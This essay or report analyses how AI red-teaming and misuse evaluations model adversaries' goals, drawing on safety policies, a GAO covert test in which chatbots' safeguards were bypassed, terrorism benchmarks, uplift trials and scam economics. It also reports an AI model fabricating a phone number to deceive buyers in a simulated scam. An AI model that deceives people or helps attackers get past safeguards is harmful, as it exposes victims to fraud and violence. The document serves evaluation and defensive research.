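# Modeling realistic adversary goals when red-teaming frontier AI systems

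## What an adversary model contains

Red-teaming means testing a system by playing the part of someone who wants to misuse or attack it. The practice comes from war games. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States. Computer security adopted the practice, and companies now hire skilled hackers to attack their own networks. AI developers borrowed it from computer security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the usual AI version as a group of testers who try to "break" a model by drawing unwanted outputs from it. For instance, a tester might pose as a fraudster and ask a chatbot in twenty different wordings for a convincing letter from a bank.

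Anyone designing a red-teaming test has to assume how skilled the adversary is, how long they will keep trying, and what their goal is. Designers tend to specify the skill and leave the goal vague. Does knowing the goal change what a developer should test, or which protections are worth having?

### Tests, uplift and safeguards

Red-teaming is one kind of misuse evaluation, which is any test of how much an AI system could help a person do deliberate harm. Another kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can score. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists, about the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work.

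A third kind, the uplift trial, estimates how much more an adversary can achieve with an AI system than without it (the "uplift") by giving one group of volunteers the system and another group only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts who had used only the internet were available for four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three.

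A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, more expensive or easier to detect. Examples include a model refusing a request and a company banning an account, checking a customer's identity or deciding not to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more narrowly, as a protective measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The wider definition is more useful here because a measure that doesn't prevent an attack may still make it more expensive, which matters a great deal to some attackers.

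Many safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Once someone has a copy, the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back, so safety depends mostly on the evaluation before release. Many large developers also publish a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and applying those rules depends on the same evaluations.

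### From threat model to adversary model

A threat model is a description of who might cause harm, how, with what resources and for what purpose. In a guide to red-teaming tools, CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a team to test its vault. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. A team playing a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the door would need personnel files instead, and lockpicks would only make the talker look suspicious. If the bank equips its testers for the wrong intruder, it may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

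Both of these intruders presumably want the money. A former employee who wants to humiliate the bank could do so with a photograph taken inside the vault, without taking any money. Better locks on the deposit boxes might stop the burglar but wouldn't stop the former employee. An adversary model is the part of a threat model that captures this sort of difference. It describes the goal, abilities and alternatives of a person or group, and the point at which they give up.

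Cybersecurity teams have long modeled the goals, resources and habitual techniques of particular attackers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with AI red teams, which often leave the threat model implicit. Official definitions have not helped much. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times, as Feffer and colleagues point out, and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, but did not specify whose attack the testers should imitate.

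### Capability, goal and their neighbors

An adversary model can describe in great detail what an adversary can do (capability) without covering what they want (goal). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) does this with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has graded tiers, with money running from under $1,000 to over $10 million and time from under a day to more than six months.

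Describing adversaries by their resources is practical because an evaluator can turn "$5,000 and one month" into a test budget, but can't directly observe a stranger's goals. However, a lone programmer with $5,000 and a free month gets the same profile whether he wants a ransom or an audience. The profile indicates how far he could get, but not whether he would try. Even the time attribute partly reflects motivation. Zhang labels its lowest tier "impulsive," which sounds more like a temperament than a resource, and how long people will work at something surely depends on what they hope to get from it.

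*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the US standards agency, covers goals in more detail. It attributes misuse risk partly to the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors. A footnote adds that a criminal organization and a state might use the same capability, automated discovery of software flaws, in different ways, and that each deserves its own threat profile. Yet the formal definition of a threat profile omits what the actor wants and includes only the malicious task, the actor, the way the actor uses the model and the mechanism of harm.

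An adversary's goal can be inferred from the rest of the model only in some cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes intent among the dimensions of a risk scenario, but treats it as following from the type of actor and the type of attack. This is reasonable for a criminal gang using ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and the study covers only economic harm, where the inference is most reliable. The inference is unreliable for a lone individual, or for any technique that serves several purposes.

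Another mistake is to treat an effect on a machine as the adversary's goal. Cisco (2025) lists 19 attacker "objectives" and calls them ultimate goals or motives. One of them is "Communication Compromise," which means intercepting, altering or impersonating the messages between an AI system and its users. Hardly anyone wants to do that for its own sake. Attackers do it to divert a payment, embarrass a politician or show that they can. A rough test is to ask what the adversary would accept instead. If a thief would be just as happy to get the money another way, the money is the goal and intercepting the messages is a means.

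An adversary model should distinguish goals from ideology, motives for joining a group, and feelings such as grievance. Ideology is a set of beliefs about how the world is and ought to be, and two people who share one can want different things from an attack, such as the repeal of a law or a place among the movement's martyrs. A recruit may join a group for friendship, wages or protection and then carry out an operation whose purpose the leaders chose, so a model of a group has to specify whose goal it describes. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering with AI systems, includes a table of threat actors that gives an insider's motivation as ideology, foreign recruitment or personal grievance, but none of these specifies what the insider would count as success.

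Intent in criminal law mostly concerns whether a person meant to do the act or bring about its result. Their motive is usually a separate matter, although many terrorism statutes make a political or ideological purpose part of the offense. Legal intent separates misuse from accident but does little to distinguish one deliberate attacker from another.

### The five parts

An adversary model that covers the adversary's goals has to answer five questions, starting with what the adversary would count as success. Many evaluators report an "attack success rate," the share of attempts that get a forbidden output from a model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparing these rates requires evaluators to define which behavior counts as success, which attack goals are in view, and what constraints and resources apply. Even a well-defined rate measures only the tester's success.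 An adversary who gets the output still has to use it to reach a goal, so an extortionist who obtains working code but never collects a payment has failed.

An adversary model also specifies the attacker's alternatives to the AI system. Sinha and colleagues write that attackers follow the path of least resistance, and they report that critics fault research on bypassing AI safeguards for ignoring easier sources of the same content, such as a web search. Researchers running uplift trials have to choose these alternatives in advance, because they determine what the comparison group can use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to an internet group and 77 to a group with AI models. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them. That rule is sensible for a trial, and it models a person with nobody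 to ask. Someone whose associates include a trained biologist starts from a higher baseline and may gain less from the same AI system.

The third question is which consequences matter to the adversary. *AI Integrity* lists the consequences of getting caught: diplomatic damage and possible sanctions for a state, prosecution for an insider, and prosecution or military retaliation for a terrorist. These deter only adversaries who care about them, and someone who expects to die in the attack has little reason to weigh a prison sentence. Someone who craves notoriety may welcome the publicity of a trial.

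A red team can most easily mislead itself about effort, the fourth part, because testers have aims and limits of their own. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept probing the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. They suggest asking of any exercise whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's. Effort also may not match ability. In the biology trial by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, the AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using all the help available, and a more determined user might have used more of it.

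The last part of an adversary model is the stopping point. A person who meets a safeguard can exit (give up), switch (turn to another target, method or tool, which researchers call substitution) or persist with the blocked route. Exit and switch need separate treatment because a safeguard can protect one target without stopping the attacker. Suppose an extortionist expects to clear $6,000 from one company and $5,000 from the next best target. A safeguard that adds $2,000 to the cost of the first attack still leaves it profitable, at $4,000, but the extortionist switches to the second company because it now pays more.

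### Four types of adversary

Four broad kinds of adversary goal are worth modeling separately because they differ in what would make the adversary stop. A profit-seeking adversary attacks for money and stops when attacking is no longer profitable. A strategic-political adversary uses harm to change what a government or population does, so it has some reason to stop if the change comes or if the harm begins to damage its cause. An expressive adversary values the act itself, or the belonging and attention it brings. A nihilistic adversary wants destruction for its own sake and makes no demand that anyone could meet.

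These are ideal types, a term from sociology for deliberately pure cases used for comparison with real ones. Real people mix them. A hacker may want both the ransom and the admiration of other hackers, a political movement may steal to fund itself, and a man who wants to destroy everything may also want to be known for it. In a mixed case, it helps to ask which goal decides when the person gives up. If the hacker would drop a lucrative target to hit a famous one, the profit-seeking model will predict his behavior badly, however much money he makes.

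### One request from four people

Suppose four equally skilled people send an AI system the same message, asking for help breaking into the office network of a regional power company and locking its files. The table lists the five parts of the adversary model for each sender, inferred from the definitions above.

| Sender | Success | Alternatives | Costs that matter | Effort | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
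| Extortionist | The company pays | Any other firm able to pay; ordinary fraud | Money, time, risk of arrest | Whatever the likely ransom justifies | Payment, or a better return elsewhere |
| Political group | A government or company reverses a decision | Protest, leaks, other targets linked to the same decision | Lost supporters, a crackdown | Months, if members and funds hold out | A concession, or a backlash that hurts the cause |
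| Attention-seeker | The right audience sees the attack and gives credit | A defaced website; a false claim of responsibility | Being ignored or mocked | Bursts, while people are watching | Attention arrives, or the audience moves on |
| Person who wants collapse | Breakdown far beyond one company | Anything that promises wider damage | Failure or early discovery | As much as they can sustain | Capture, exhaustion or a change of heart |

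A test that measures only whether the model produced working help would give all four senders the same score. That score fits the extortionist fairly well, since without real access there is usually nothing to sell back. It understates the danger from the attention-seeker, who might be satisfied with a half-finished intrusion and a convincing screenshot. For the person who wants collapse, locking office files is only a small first step, so a more informative test would measure whether the model keeps helping as the plan grows. The political group may need an attack that stays on its target, because shutting down a hospital by mistake could lose it the public support it wants.

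There is a reasonable case for testing only what an AI model can do, without modeling the adversary. Developers see the message but not the sender, and senders can lie about their goals. If a model cannot provide dangerous help, it cannot provide it to anyone, whatever their motive. NIST also warns that organizations may be unable to accurately simulate a malicious actor's resources, time or expertise. Motives are even harder to simulate than resources. Testing for capability alone may well be the right policy when a single successful user would be a catastrophe.

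Most of a developer's decisions are less stark, such as how many hours to give the red team, what the team should count as a win, and whether to spend the next dollar on better refusals, faster account bans or a delayed release. As CSET stresses, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, so the choice of adversary determines which weaknesses anyone looks for. A two-day delay might send the extortionist elsewhere but not deter the person who wants collapse. Whether real offenders give up at the points shown in the table is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from research on crime and terrorism.

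## How current evaluations describe and simulate adversaries

AI developers have already had to describe adversaries in their frontier safety policies. These policies typically set a threshold at the point where a model could help a certain kind of person do serious harm, so the developer has to specify what kind of person. Zhang collected these descriptions from twelve developers' policies as of April 21, 2026, covering offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

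### Adversaries in safety policies

Eight of the twelve companies describe adversaries by skill or resources. For CBRN weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert," Microsoft to a "medium-skilled actor" and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors." Magic, a startup, gives the most specific profile. Its section on cyberattacks describes a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing. Zhang found no description of any adversary in the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia.

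Hardly any of the wording describes what these people want. OpenAI mentions "terrorists" and "professional hackers," the technology company G42 mentions "a determined actor," and Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries." A determined or incentivized actor will presumably try hard, but neither word specifies a goal. "Terrorists" is more specific, yet it could cover a group seeking a change in government policy, a young man seeking fame, and a sect that wants the world to end. Zhang extracted only the phrases that describe actors, so a policy may discuss motives elsewhere. Still, evaluators have to build their tests from the description attached to the threshold.

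Descriptions of adversary skill are also vague. Zhang asks what separates medium skill from low skill, and whether "pass@5" or "pass@100" better reflects an adversary's time and money. These scores count a task as solved if any of 5, or any of 100, attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, the model solves the task about 10% of the time under pass@5 and about 87% under pass@100. A company could report either number for the same model and the same "low-skilled actor," because the label doesn't specify how long the person keeps trying.

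Companies' safety policies are vague about more than adversaries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many risk thresholds relied on words such as "severe." The scores reflect written commitments, so a company may well use more precise adversary profiles internally.

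Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on preset categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Those categories cover adversaries who need a large or sophisticated attack. Someone who wants notoriety from a shooting needs neither a pathogen nor malware, so they could fall outside these policies.

Policy wording also changes quickly. Anthropic and Meta issued new versions in the month of Zhang's survey, and Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions. These developers arguably need them most, because they can't withdraw a released model if they discover that they planned for the wrong adversary.

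### From RAND's levels to Zhang's six attributes

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a more exact scale in 2024 for a different problem, the theft of AI models. As Zhang summarizes it, the scale has five levels of operational capacity:

1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. leading cyber-capable institutions on standard operations
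5. the top cyber-capable institutions on their highest-priority operations

The levels reflect attackers' headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. For instance, a level 2 attacker is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

Google DeepMind uses the scale to argue that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at level 3. This usefully separates the people who would misuse a model from those who could steal it. The top of the scale does take motivation into account, though. Levels 4 and 5 differ partly in how much priority the institution gives the operation, which depends on how badly it wants the model.

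Zhang used RAND's levels and other threat research to build a general taxonomy in which an evaluator picks one tier, or a range of tiers, for each of six attributes.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses existing AI interfaces | Runs own copy of a model | Builds tools around models | Alters a model's parameters | Extends what is possible |
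| Prior domain knowledge | None relevant | Knows concepts, follows protocols | Can plan an approach | Works and troubleshoots alone | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | 1–4 people doing everything | About 4–12, informal leadership | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | No fifth tier |
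| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

The money tiers reflect what attackers have spent. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the sarin program of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, about $69 million. Zhang bases the time tiers on 272 US terrorism cases with usable dates. A quarter of the attackers planned for 20 days or less, and a quarter for 286 days or more. However, people who consider an attack for a week and then lose interest rarely leave court records, so these figures mostly describe people who persisted.

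The taxonomy omits goals by design. Zhang set out to classify the capacities that would help someone cause harm with an AI system, and a finished profile contains no identity or affiliation. Capacities are easier to turn into a test than goals. For example, a knowledge tier determines whom to recruit. Developers who worry about different adversaries can also compare results if they use the same scale.

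Adversaries can also easily hide their goals. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of the US Government Accountability Office argues that AI systems cannot currently work out "the morals or the cause behind the question." A safeguard that depends on knowing the user's real motive may therefore fail against anyone willing to lie about it.

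Zhang's own examples give one reason to include goals in adversary profiles. One example is an ideologically committed graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone with little money and has pursued an attack for several months. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds and a horizon of less than a week, which Zhang attributes to their interest in quick payoffs. In both cases, Zhang mentions the goal in the prose, where it helps explain the time tier, but leaves it out of the profile. An evaluator who started with only skills and money would have little basis for choosing between a week and six months.

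Capacities also change with commitment. A person who cares enough can save money, learn a technique or find collaborators, so a profile accurate in January may be wrong by June. Alongside the table of tiers, an evaluator could add a sentence on what the person wants and when they would stop. Goals don't fit in the table itself because they can't be ranked as tiers. Wanting a ransom, for example, is neither above nor below wanting an audience.

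### The GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without telling their developers. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios and tested it once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Two chatbots produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm, each in less than 12 hours.

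The information counted as a success only if it was sufficient to plan and execute an attack. GAO checked this through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. This criterion is stricter than getting a model to produce a forbidden sentence, because the experts judged whether the plans would work, but it does not show that a particular person could carry one out.

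All four chatbots resisted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO persisted and got past the safeguards each time. FedScoop reports that one company discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and noted that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections toward something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators still got the information they wanted.

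Each has a point, but about a different kind of adversary. If refusals and redirections had come at random in two of every three replies, someone who gave up at the first one would have had about a 1 in 240 chance of getting through five prompts. Real refusals probably cluster around the most dangerous requests, so the true odds could be quite different. GAO's investigators would not have given up, because their job was to get through. Their results are good evidence about persistent adversaries, but they don't show how many would-be attackers are that persistent.

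The scenarios also left many choices to the chatbots. All four suggested a method and specific locations, and three suggested timing. Leaving these choices open fits an adversary who wants casualties or disruption and doesn't much mind where. But a political group would normally care a lot about the target, and a man with a grudge against his former employer already has one. A more relevant test for them would fix the target in advance and measure whether the chatbot helps with it, since that target may be easier or harder than the one the chatbot would have picked.

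GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but argues that the chatbots helped by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. That would matter most to an impatient person who might otherwise have lost interest, since someone prepared to plan for 286 days could do the reading themselves. But four tests with no comparison group can't establish how much time the chatbots saved. The 12 hours also exclude any preparation the investigators did during an audit that ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

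The test also doesn't support a ranking of the four products, because one run per chatbot, split across two scenarios, is too little for a comparison. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring.

### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, puts a standard set of requests to far more models. The round it released in October 2026, described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, tested over 130 models with hundreds of questions an attack planner could ask. A model fails if it gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scores below 90 out of 100, and three in five models failed.

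News reports differ on which models that figure describes. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's summary of the CBS story, *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, applies it to models whose safeguards had been removed, and adds that the original versions refused such requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 97 before the alteration and about 3 afterwards. If Anadolu is right, the three-in-five figure is mostly a warning about open-weight models, not the chatbots most people use. The altered models rarely refuse, so it hardly matters whether a refusal would have discouraged the person using them.

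A smaller test covered 27 models. Demirel (2026), in *Yapay zekâ modellerine terör güvenliği testi*, reported that the models gave usable information in response to about a third of terrorism-related requests. The October figure is a share of models rather than requests, so the rise from a third to three in five doesn't show that models became more dangerous.

The rule that one bad answer fails a model suits a very thorough adversary. Suppose a model answers just 1 of 300 requests, and that request concerns mass casualties. The model fails, which is the right result if the adversary will try all 300. But a person who picks three of the requests at random has a 1% chance of finding the one that works. The strict rule makes sense for a developer worried about catastrophe, but the share of models that fail it doesn't measure the share of would-be attackers who get help.

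Some of the prompts opened by stating that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm. Few real attackers would admit this. A model that helps after such a statement would probably also help someone who hid their intent, so a failure to refuse is informative. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because the model may be reacting only to the statement.

Scoring answers one at a time also leaves out what the user does next. After a refusal, a real person might close the window (exit), try another chatbot (switch) or reword the question (persist).

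A test by CNN and the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate measured whether chatbots tried to dissuade users from violence, as well as whether they helped. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes simulated users who were planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, although Claude discouraged it in 76%. Discouragement may have a large effect on a wavering teenager and very little on a committed assassin, but a test with simulated users can't measure that effect.

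### Volunteers in uplift trials

Uplift trials involve real people making their own decisions. In the biology trial by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, the novices with AI had access to several models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini Deep Research, so they could take a question to another model if one was unhelpful. This represents a person who tries different models, which is more realistic than limiting each participant to one company's product.

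The trial is less realistic about time. Its longest time limit for a set of problems, 13 hours, falls in Zhang's lowest time tier, as do the 12 hours of GAO's test. In the terrorism cases with usable dates, about three quarters of the attackers planned for more than 20 days. Zhang also points out that participants may spend the start of a session getting used to an unfamiliar setup, so a short test can underestimate someone who has months to practice.

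Novice volunteers are a reasonable stand-in for untrained people, but not for Zhang's microbiologist, who already has the knowledge and mainly needs help with planning. Zhang suggests testing that profile with experts and giving them planning tasks instead of factual questions.

Finding volunteers with the right motivation is harder. Volunteers have no cause or grudge driving them, and may stop trying when a problem gets tedious. But they also don't have to overcome fear of arrest or doubts about killing people, and the researchers choose the task for them. Outside a trial, someone who is easily discouraged might never get as far as the first problem. A trial can therefore underestimate what a committed person would achieve and overestimate what a hesitant one would.

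AI's effect on how many people keep working on an attack could matter as much as its effect on their chance of success. Suppose 1,000 people think about an attack, 5 of them keep working on it, and each of those has a 1 in 10 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5. If AI raises the chance of success to 4 in 10, the expected number rises to 2. It also rises to 2 if the chance of success stays the same but AI makes the early steps so quick that 20 people keep going instead of 5. An uplift trial could detect the higher chance of success, but it would miss the increase in the number of people who keep going, because the researchers recruit the participants and give them the task.

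## Adversaries who attack for money

Economic theory predicts that people who want money will keep working on an attack as long as it pays better than their other options. Profit-seeking adversaries are the easiest of the four types to model because researchers can observe or estimate many of their costs and returns.

### Becker's model of crime

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 essay, assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected value to them exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. In its simplest form, an attack is worthwhile when

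s × G > (1 − s) × F + c

Here, s is the chance of success, G is the gain, F is the penalty for failure, and c is the cost of trying, including whatever the attacker could have earned honestly in that time. Becker's formula differs slightly because in it a convicted offender keeps the proceeds and then pays the penalty.

The simple version also assumes that attackers care only about averages, whereas Becker allowed for people who like or dislike risk. A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine and a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine both cost $1,000 on average, but someone who likes risk will mind the second more. Becker noted a widespread belief that the certainty of punishment deters offenders more than its severity, and showed that, if this is true, offenders must like risk. Frequent account bans might then deter a fraudster more than a rare prosecution with the same average cost.

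Becker counted "psychic" income as part of the gain, G, so his model can cover almost anyone. A vandal who values a broken window at $500 satisfies the inequality just as a burglar does. But the model then predicts little unless we can measure the vandal's pleasure, so for the profit-seeking type, G has to mean money.

### The price of a conversation

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) studies a common scam on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The fee is small, so the scam pays only if the scammer can talk to many buyers cheaply.

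Suppose a scammer pays a worker 60 cents per conversation, and 1 buyer in 100 sends $70. Each failed attempt costs another 5 cents on average, because some buyers report the account and the scammer has to replace it. Each conversation then brings in 70 cents on average and costs about 65 cents, so 10,000 conversations make a profit of about $500. If a new identity check adds 10 cents to the cost of each conversation, the same 10,000 conversations lose about $500, even though buyers are no more careful than before.

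AI can have the opposite effect. Squire had ten AI models play the seller in 1,200 conversations, with the same model also playing the buyer. Running both sides cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. If the scammer's cost falls from 60 cents to 1.5 cents and nothing else changes, the success rate needed to break even falls from about 1 in 108 to about 1 in 1,078.

Suppose 1 in 80 people in a group of 100,000 would pay a scammer, and 1 in 500 in another group of 900,000. A scammer who pays wages can profit only from the first group, which contains 1,250 victims. A scammer who uses AI can profit from both groups, which raises the number of victims to 3,050, even if the AI is no more persuasive than the worker it replaced.

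Squire's cost figure is more informative than the success rate. AI buyers paid in 61% of conversations, but they had been instructed to want the furniture. The experiment also left out the work of creating accounts and listings. In the example above, replacing reported accounts becomes the largest expense once conversation is nearly free, so closing accounts quickly may hurt the scammer more than making each conversation slightly more expensive.

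Larger frauds also depend on labor. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examined romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with a victim before asking for money. About 87% of the workforce handles repetitive, scripted text conversations, which AI could take over at lower cost. Insiders interviewed for the study said scammers routinely use language models to translate messages and draft replies.

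A test that looks only for dangerous information could therefore miss what a fraudster gains. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai et al., 2026) found that AI models gave limited useful information on such crimes when testers didn't use advanced methods of bypassing safeguards. This is more reassuring about beginners who need instructions than about experienced scammers who already know what to say and want a model to repeat it thousands of times.

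Assuming that the adversary wants money also changes what counts as a successful test. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to play the seller or warned the buyer in only 7 of Squire's 120 conversations. In 88 others, it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which is worthless to a scammer with nothing to deliver. The buyer paid in advance in the remaining 25. An evaluator who counted only refusals would badly overstate how much a scammer could earn by using the model.

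### Choosing victims and knowing when to stop

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, assumed that online attackers run a negligible risk of arrest, and that wasted effort is their main problem. Let d be the share of people who would pay if approached, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of approaching someone who yields nothing. Approaching everyone is profitable only if

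d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, approaching everyone is profitable only when the gain from each victim is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted approach. Otherwise the attacker has to choose targets using imperfect clues, such as where someone lives or works. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost. If 10% of people would pay, the most profitable strategy makes victims of about 8.2% of the population. If only 1% would pay, it makes victims of 0.34%. Potential victims are ten times rarer, but actual victims fall by a factor of 24 because approaching people who look less promising is no longer profitable.

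Herley argues that scam emails tell implausible stories about Nigerian fortunes to put off skeptics, who would otherwise waste the scammer's time. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but the correspondence that follows takes hours. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners use the familiar story because it takes little effort, and mostly fail.

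AI may help to settle whether Herley is right. If he is, scammers who can hold conversations for a cent or two have less reason to screen people out, so their opening messages should become more believable. Cheap conversation would also weaken scambaiting, in which people pose as victims to waste a scammer's time, because wasted time costs a scammer who pays wages much more than one who pays for computing. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models how attackers adapt to AI systems that scambait.

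Total profit is the average profit per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, so a profit-seeker may prefer thousands of small thefts to one spectacular attack. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites FBI figures of $20.9 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, across more than a million complaints. Evaluators learn little about this sort of adversary from testing one elaborate attack. The attacker's cost per payment across many attempts is a better measure.

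Profit-seekers should also avoid harm that brings in no money, since it takes effort and attracts the police. But they have no such reason to avoid harm that cuts their costs. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* found that romance-baiting relies heavily on coerced labor, and Squire cites a UN estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams. Many of the people typing the messages are therefore not seeking profit. They may be trying to avoid a beating, and a safeguard that makes the scam less profitable affects them only through their captors.

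Reputation matters when a criminal needs someone's trust more than once. A ransomware victim has little reason to pay a gang known for not restoring files. A delivery-fee scammer, who never deals with the same buyer again, can invent an identity. In Squire's test, the AI model Kimi gave a wary buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and got paid in all of them.

Finally, a profit-seeker should stop once the next attempt is expected to cost more than it brings in, and may run out of money sooner. Suppose each attempt costs $20, 1 in 1,000 succeeds, and a success brings in $20,000. Herley calculates that an attacker with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. A red team with a generous budget would keep going and might report a weakness that few criminals could afford to exploit. Herley notes that an attacker would attack everyone only if they had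 unlimited resources and placed infinite value on each target.

### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by the research organization SaferAI, estimates how AI changes the harm from nine kinds of attack. The levels in the table are RAND's and range from amateurs (1) to the most capable state institutions (5).

| Scenario | Level | What the attacker wants |
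|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Payments redirected to a false account |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | 2 | Payment for not publishing the data |
| Selling access to company networks | 2 | Income from selling stolen passwords |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Disruption, sometimes with a ransom |
| Ransomware against a smaller firm | 3 | About $100,000 per ransom |
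| Ransomware against a large firm | 3 | About $1 million per ransom |
| Sabotage of a regional power utility | 4 | An outage during a future crisis |
| Sabotage of a major power utility | 4 | A larger outage during a future crisis |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | 5 | Designs, source code and project plans |

Each model estimates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. Researchers choose the scenarios, break each into these factors and estimate the factors for attacks made without AI. They then select benchmarks, ask experts how each factor would change if an AI could solve a given benchmark task, and combine the answers by drawing thousands of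 random samples from the experts' ranges.

In the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, the attackers' business may be close to break-even. In the baseline, a group of about ten people makes 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. About 10% succeed technically, and about 30% of those victims pay. The group therefore collects six ransoms, or $600,000. Many groups rent their ransomware from a provider that takes about a fifth, which leaves $48,000 per member before other expenses. For comparison, the study uses a rough figure of $30,000 a year for a Russian cybersecurity expert's salary. If defenders cut ransoms from six to three, each member would get at most $24,000, which is less than that salary.

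Speed also matters to these groups. The study cites the security company Secureworks, which found that the average time ransomware attackers spend inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks suggests that attackers are choosing simpler operations to avoid detection. This fits a business that limits its effort, although better tools could also explain part of the change.

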